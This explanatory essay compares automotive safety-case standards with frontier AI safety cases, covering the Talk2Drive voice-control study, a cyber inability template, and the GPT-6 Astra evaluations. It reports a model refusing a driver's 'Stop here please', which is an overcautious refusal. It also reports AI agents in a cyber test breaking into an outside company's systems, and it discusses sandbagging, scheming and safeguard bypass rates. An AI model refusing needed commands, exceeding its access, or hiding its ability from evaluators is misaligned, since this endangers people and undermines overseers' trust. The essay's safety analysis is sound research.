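Another option is to monitor the inputs while the car is driving. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) discusses methods that detect when incoming data differ from the training data, so that the vehicle can respond with a safeguard. Such a monitor might catch a snowstorm if the training data included none, but it offers less protection when the network makes a mistake on an ordinary-looking scene.

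ISO/PAS 8800 also has headings for "continual, periodic re-evaluation" of the argument during operation, for collecting field data, and for retraining and re-approving the model. Repeated review can correct a wrong estimate of how often glare occurs. It is less reliable for missed detections, because a car that overlooks a pedestrian may leave no record that one was there. The developer needs a second sensor, a human report or a later inspection of the video to discover the error.

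### A language model in the control chain

These methods assume a component with a narrow task, such as finding pedestrians. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, examines what happens when the component is a general-purpose language model. It uses Talk2Drive, an open-source system that lets people control a car by voice. A speech recogniser transcribes the driver's words, a language model chooses one of several small programs, and that program operates the vehicle.

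The researchers tested four models in a sandbox with the same 30 spoken commands, ten each for a highway, an intersection and a car park. They timed the responses and compared each chosen program with the one a simple keyword rule selected.

| Model | Mean response time | Longest response time | Agreement with keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 21 of 30 |
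| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (language model only) | 105.1 s | 19 of 30 |

At 60 km/h, a car travels about 50 metres in the time GPT-5.2 takes, on average, to respond. Feakins and colleagues conclude that models which reason step by step before answering are entirely unsuitable for automotive use. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, which comes from one such model in one configuration and an abandoned attempt with another. Newer models have replaced all four models, so the timings may be out of date.

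The agreement figures don't measure accuracy, because a model that repeats the keyword rule's mistake counts as agreeing with it. For "Please speed up", the rule and all four models chose a lane change to the left. Some errors began before the language model received any input. When the driver asked to slow down and move to the right lane, the speech recogniser passed empty text to Claude Opus 4.5, and the system chose a lane change to the left. In another run, the recogniser turned an English sentence into Welsh, and GPT-5.2 still picked the expected program. A safety case would have to explain why the system acts on empty or badly wrong transcripts.

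In the most striking failure, the driver said "Stop here please" and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered, "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request." The other three models chose to stop. A single refusal in 30 commands cannot show how often this happens, and the paper presents it only as proof that it can. It still complicates a safety argument, because model developers train models to refuse some requests as a safety measure, yet refusing to stop a car is itself a hazard.

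### When someone else trained the model

Feakins and colleagues wrote out a safety argument for the voice-control system, with one branch on slow responses and another on value alignment, which means behaving in line with human values and intentions. They marked several parts as incomplete. Much of the difficulty comes from the carmaker's limited access to the model. A carmaker that buys access to a closed language model has to argue for it without being able to inspect the training data, choose different data or review the training decisions. Gauerhof and colleagues, by contrast, could check their dataset for missing umbrellas and pelican crossings.

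ISO/PAS 8800 offers limited help with value alignment, which it covers in a few short sections. These suggest measures including adversarial testing, specifying values and reward modelling. A carmaker can test the finished model and give it written instructions, but the company that trains the model usually does the reward modelling. According to ISO's scope statement, the document covers interactions with AI outside the vehicle that affect the vehicle's safety, but not the development of that AI. A carmaker using a remote model would therefore have to address the model's effects on the car, but it could use the document only as a reference for how the supplier built the model.

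Further training on driving commands might make the model more suitable, and Feakins and colleagues think a carmaker would need to do this thoroughly before deployment. But Ullrich and colleagues point out that fine-tuning changes a model's weights and so makes earlier validation obsolete. This would weaken the supplier's evidence, and the carmaker would have to validate the changed model again for its own use.

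Perception systems can have the same problem in a milder form. The stop-sign developers in Hawkins's example start from a network that an autonomous truck had used, reasoning that the driving scenes are similar. They can at least retrain it on their own images and test it on a narrow task with known right answers. For a language model that accepts any sentence a driver might say, the carmaker would need far more from the supplier, and Feakins and colleagues leave open what the supplier should have to provide.

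## How far the procedure carries over to frontier AI

A company that trains a language model could write its own safety case for a carmaker to build on. Since 2024, researchers have been working out what such a case might contain for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones. Their proposals resemble ISO/TS 5083 in places, but searches for the specification by name found no frontier AI publication that cites it.

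### Who cites the specification

The publications that do cite ISO/TS 5083 are about vehicles. Loba et al. and Chen et al. refer to it in their proposals for structuring safety arguments. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), which covers the risk remaining in a finished driving system, cites it with the date of its 2024 draft. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) uses it alongside UL 4600 to fill the gap that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 leave for automated driving.

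Timing explains some of this, since the first papers on frontier safety cases came out in 2024, before ISO published the specification in April 2025. Later authors have also used other sources. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) want frontier developers to learn from established safety engineering, but they cite ISO 26262, not ISO/TS 5083. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) mention automated vehicles only as one of several fields with established risk standards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, quotes a British defence standard and cites Waymo's safety case.

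That defence standard, 00-56, has a definition very close to ISO's. The 2007 edition, which Feakins and colleagues quote, requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe in a particular application and environment. ISO's definition uses "claim" instead of "case" and refers to a given feature of an automated driving system instead of a given application. The similarity does not show that ISO's drafters borrowed the wording, much less that frontier safety cases derive from ISO/TS 5083.

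In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) say that a 2021 set of templates, written mainly for autonomous transport vehicles, influenced how they structured their own. This is a documented link to vehicles, though not through ISO. They add that the older literature offers only a basic method and may not transfer well.

### An inability argument, step by step

Their template is for an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question, even with no safeguards in place. The harm here is cyberattack. A developer would go through much the same steps as a carmaker:

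1. **Stated use.** The developer specifies the release: to a few customers or worldwide, and through the company's own servers or as a file that anyone can download.
2. **Acceptance criterion.** The model must pose no unacceptable cyber risk.
3. **Risk scenarios.** Each one combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technically able person with no security training uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
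4. **Sub-claims.** The model cannot raise that person's performance to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice on two sets of practice tasks, one on finding weaknesses and one on exploiting them.
5. **Evaluations.** Testers run the tasks and show that they drew out the model's full ability.
6. **Monitoring.** After release, the developer watches for new kinds of attack, revises the case if they appear, and can take the model offline in an emergency.

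The developer starts with the easiest scenarios, reasoning that a model that cannot help with basic attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. This saves a lot of testing, but it assumes that attacks rank in the same order of difficulty for the model as for people.

The practice tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player recovers a hidden string from a computer system. They are easy to mark, but a score means little until someone has measured how well a novice and an apprentice do with only an internet search. Goemans and colleagues point out that volunteers in such a study may lack a real attacker's motivation. They also warn that evaluators under commercial pressure might pick tasks the model does badly on. They call these reasons for doubt "defeaters" and write them into the argument where they apply.

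The hardest part is showing that the model could not have done better. Depending on the attacker, testers may have to try many prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, and train it further on examples of the task. Even then, a hostile government might have a better private collection of software flaws to train it on. The template allows for this by setting the capability limit low enough to leave a margin.

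Risks are harder to add up for frontier AI than under the quantitative risk norm for cars. A frontier developer has to claim that the risks from cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control are acceptable both individually and together. Because there are no numbers to add, the template relies mostly on outside experts and government authorities to judge whether the combined risk is acceptable.

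### When the model passes the test

An inability argument fails once a model is shown to have the capability in question. OpenAI reached that point with GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026. It first said that it could not rule out "Critical", its highest rating for cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, then confirmed the rating. In expert-led tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

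Outside evidence followed in December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The network took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The models worked without human help.

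| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The undefended network and the extra access make the result less alarming for a well-defended company. But an inability argument calls for testing without safeguards, so their absence is no reason to discount the result as evidence against such an argument.

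AISI did not test the template's exact claim, because no novice took part and the target was not national infrastructure. But a model that can break into a hardened network by itself could very probably help a novice do it. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues called attacks by AI systems acting alone speculative and left them for later work. An inability claim about this network would still hold for GPT-5.6 Sol, which shows that such a case is closely tied to one model.

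*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates models' cyber abilities, found a meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, a milder result than AISI's. The two organizations ran different tests, so both findings can be right. But a developer who wanted to keep an inability claim could have cited Irregular's tests alone, so a reviewer has to ask how the developer chose the evaluations.

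A safety case for either Astra model therefore has to rest on safeguards. OpenAI's post outlines such an argument but is not a full safety case. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests that tried to bypass its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers screen for abuse, and at first only a small group of testers has access to the most advanced cyber functions.

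A refusal rate of 91.5% would not be enough alone. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The other layers are meant to stop harmful requests that the model fails to refuse, much as a car's radar can detect objects that its camera misses. But the layers may fail together, as a car's sensors may in fog, because a request disguised well enough to get past the model may also get past the classifier.

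### What a frontier model lacks

A car's safety case holds only within its operational design domain (ODD), such as dry motorways below 60 km/h. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this kind of assessment "downstream" because it examines a system in the setting where people use it. Work on frontier AI is typically "upstream", meaning that researchers assess whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, whatever the application. People can ask a chatbot about anything, so its developer has no comparable list of conditions.

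Developers can still restrict who uses a model and which tools it has. OpenAI's limits on advanced cyber work resemble a carmaker's decision to leave lane changes out of an automated driving system. Unlike the carmaker, the developer has to show that the limits hold against people who will try to get past them. The problem is worse for a downloadable model because the developer cannot recall the copies.

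Frontier AI also has no agreed acceptance criterion. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative one because nobody can yet evaluate numerical limits for frontier AI reliably, and they thought a number would suggest more rigour than the evidence allows. They leave it to someone outside the safety case to decide how much risk is acceptable given the benefits. The benchmark for automated cars is a human driver, and a partial equivalent for frontier AI is a novice with an internet search. However, comparison with a novice measures skill and gives little indication of how much damage would follow. It also misses attacks that become more frequent without becoming more skilful, as Goemans and colleagues acknowledge.

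Even the meaning of harm is unsettled. Under ISO/TS 5083, a cyberattack that cost billions and injured nobody would not count as harm. In a 2024 paper on justifying the safety of advanced AI, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues define a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask when a flaw such as a badly specified goal becomes a hazard under such a definition, and who decides.

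They also note that if risk is probability times severity, even a negligible chance of human extinction seems to make the risk infinite. To avoid this, they use ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a test that weighs further safety measures against their cost. But the same problem arises there, because almost no cost looks disproportionate when the harm is unlimited.

Carmakers can check their reasoning against crash rates, but frontier developers have no comparable check for catastrophes. Suppose, for illustration, that society would accept one catastrophe per thousand years of a model's use. By the same arithmetic as for test miles, showing with 95% confidence that a model meets this standard would take about 3,000 years of use without a catastrophe. A model can have a successor within months, as when GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra within three months.

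Carmakers get around a similar problem by studying frequent events, such as pedestrians stepping into the road. A frontier developer can partly do the same by counting misuse attempts and testing how many get past its safeguards. But nobody has comparable data on how often a successful attempt would lead to disaster, and the number of attempts could jump as soon as someone publishes a working method.

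A language model, unlike a pedestrian detector, might perform worse because it is being tested. Goemans and colleagues include this possibility, known as sandbagging, but judged in 2024 that models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. They suggest training the model further on the task as a check, since an ability would be hard to keep hidden through such training, but they accept that this method can fail.

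A developer who relies on a low test score needs some evidence that the model was not sandbagging, or deliberately holding back, and later work gives more reason to check. Feakins and colleagues cite 2025 work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, who used a training method to reduce the risk of scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend, from over 10% to under 1%. Scheming covers more than sandbagging, so these figures do not show how common sandbagging is.

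### Should the argument start before release?

Feakins and colleagues have a more basic objection. In their view, frontier safety cases justify releasing a finished model on the grounds that tests found nothing wrong with it, and neglect the rest of its life cycle. They compare this with aerospace, where engineering decisions throughout development make a system safe to use, and testing is one step among many. They would want a frontier model's safety case to cover decisions about training data and about designs that might hide the model's reasoning, with evidence continuing until the developer retires the model. ISO/TS 5083 is consistent with their view, since its clauses run from the definition of a feature to its operation on the road.

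The 2024 proposals are deliberately narrower. Clymer and colleagues address only deployment decisions, though they say their framework could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) describe a document that a developer typically prepares before a major decision. They see this safety case, which covers one system, as an addition to the company's general safety framework, which covers the organisation. Feakins and colleagues concede that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the life cycle.

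How much the objection matters depends on the safety argument. If a model cannot carry out an attack, the history of its training adds little. If the case relies on safeguards and the model's good behaviour, a reviewer needs to know how the developer produced them. Events in 2026 also support the objection. OpenAI reports that AI agents running a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. OpenAI then paused some of its training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks to strengthen its defences. A safety case that begins with the decision to release a model would not cover harm done while testing it.

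Feakins and colleagues also criticise the cyber template for giving no argument that connects its evidence of monitoring and emergency plans to its claim that novel attacks pose no unacceptable risk. They are right that one is needed, because evidence of monitoring can show that the developer would notice an attack, but not that it would notice in time. Goemans and colleagues list this problem as a defeater and leave the remedy to a fuller safety case.

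The alternative that Feakins and colleagues sketch also has gaps. It covers two hazards, a model that deceives its developers and a model that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and places controls in development, deployment and later use. For the weapons hazard, the developer accepts that it cannot remove all dangerous knowledge from the training data, trains the model to refuse, adds further safeguards, and has someone formally accept the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues do not say how large the remaining risk is or how anyone would decide it is small enough.

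### The BIG argument

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, puts the model inside a larger case. It proposes an argument that is balanced (it weighs safety alongside other ethical concerns such as privacy), integrated (it joins the technical and social sides of assurance) and grounded (it keeps to established safety practice, including attention to context). They intend it for both narrow systems and those built on frontier models.

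This approach supplies some of the information that the upstream work lacks. A hospital that uses a language model to talk to patients can say who will use it and for what, and can estimate the harm from a wrong answer. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, apply the BIG argument to organisations that build closed models into safety-critical products, which are in the same position as the carmaker with a voice-control system. The approach depends on someone being responsible for the whole system. When an anonymous customer uses a general model to attack a third party, only the model's developer can make the argument, and the developer faces the upstream questions again.

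### Will companies write them?

Companies may never produce safety cases that justify high confidence. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (January 2025) observed that no frontier company had yet published one. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, but Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that a case covering all of a frontier model's risks was not yet feasible. They also noted that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model from the market, which a failed safety case might require.

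Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence, because writing safety cases makes people reason worse. The worry is reasonable, since someone whose job is to argue that a product is safe may stop looking for signs that it is not. Safety engineers call this problem "paper safety", and Feakins and colleagues trace the term to the official review of the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. They reply to Greenblatt that making a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risk, from the start of development.

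The reason for writing safety cases anyway is that developers already make safety arguments without spelling them out. A company that publishes test scores and then releases a model implies that the scores make the release acceptable. Goemans and colleagues expect even an imperfect safety case to make that reasoning more rigorous and to show where people disagree. Buhl and colleagues add that a developer could use a safety case to explain how it applied the more subjective parts of its safety framework.

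The cyber template, for example, puts the argument in writing, so a reviewer who reads AISI's results can see that one of its claims, that the model cannot make a novice more dangerous, no longer holds for the Astra models. The reviewer can also see which conclusions depended on that claim. The plans for monitoring and emergency withdrawal remain useful, but the developer now also has to justify the safeguards.
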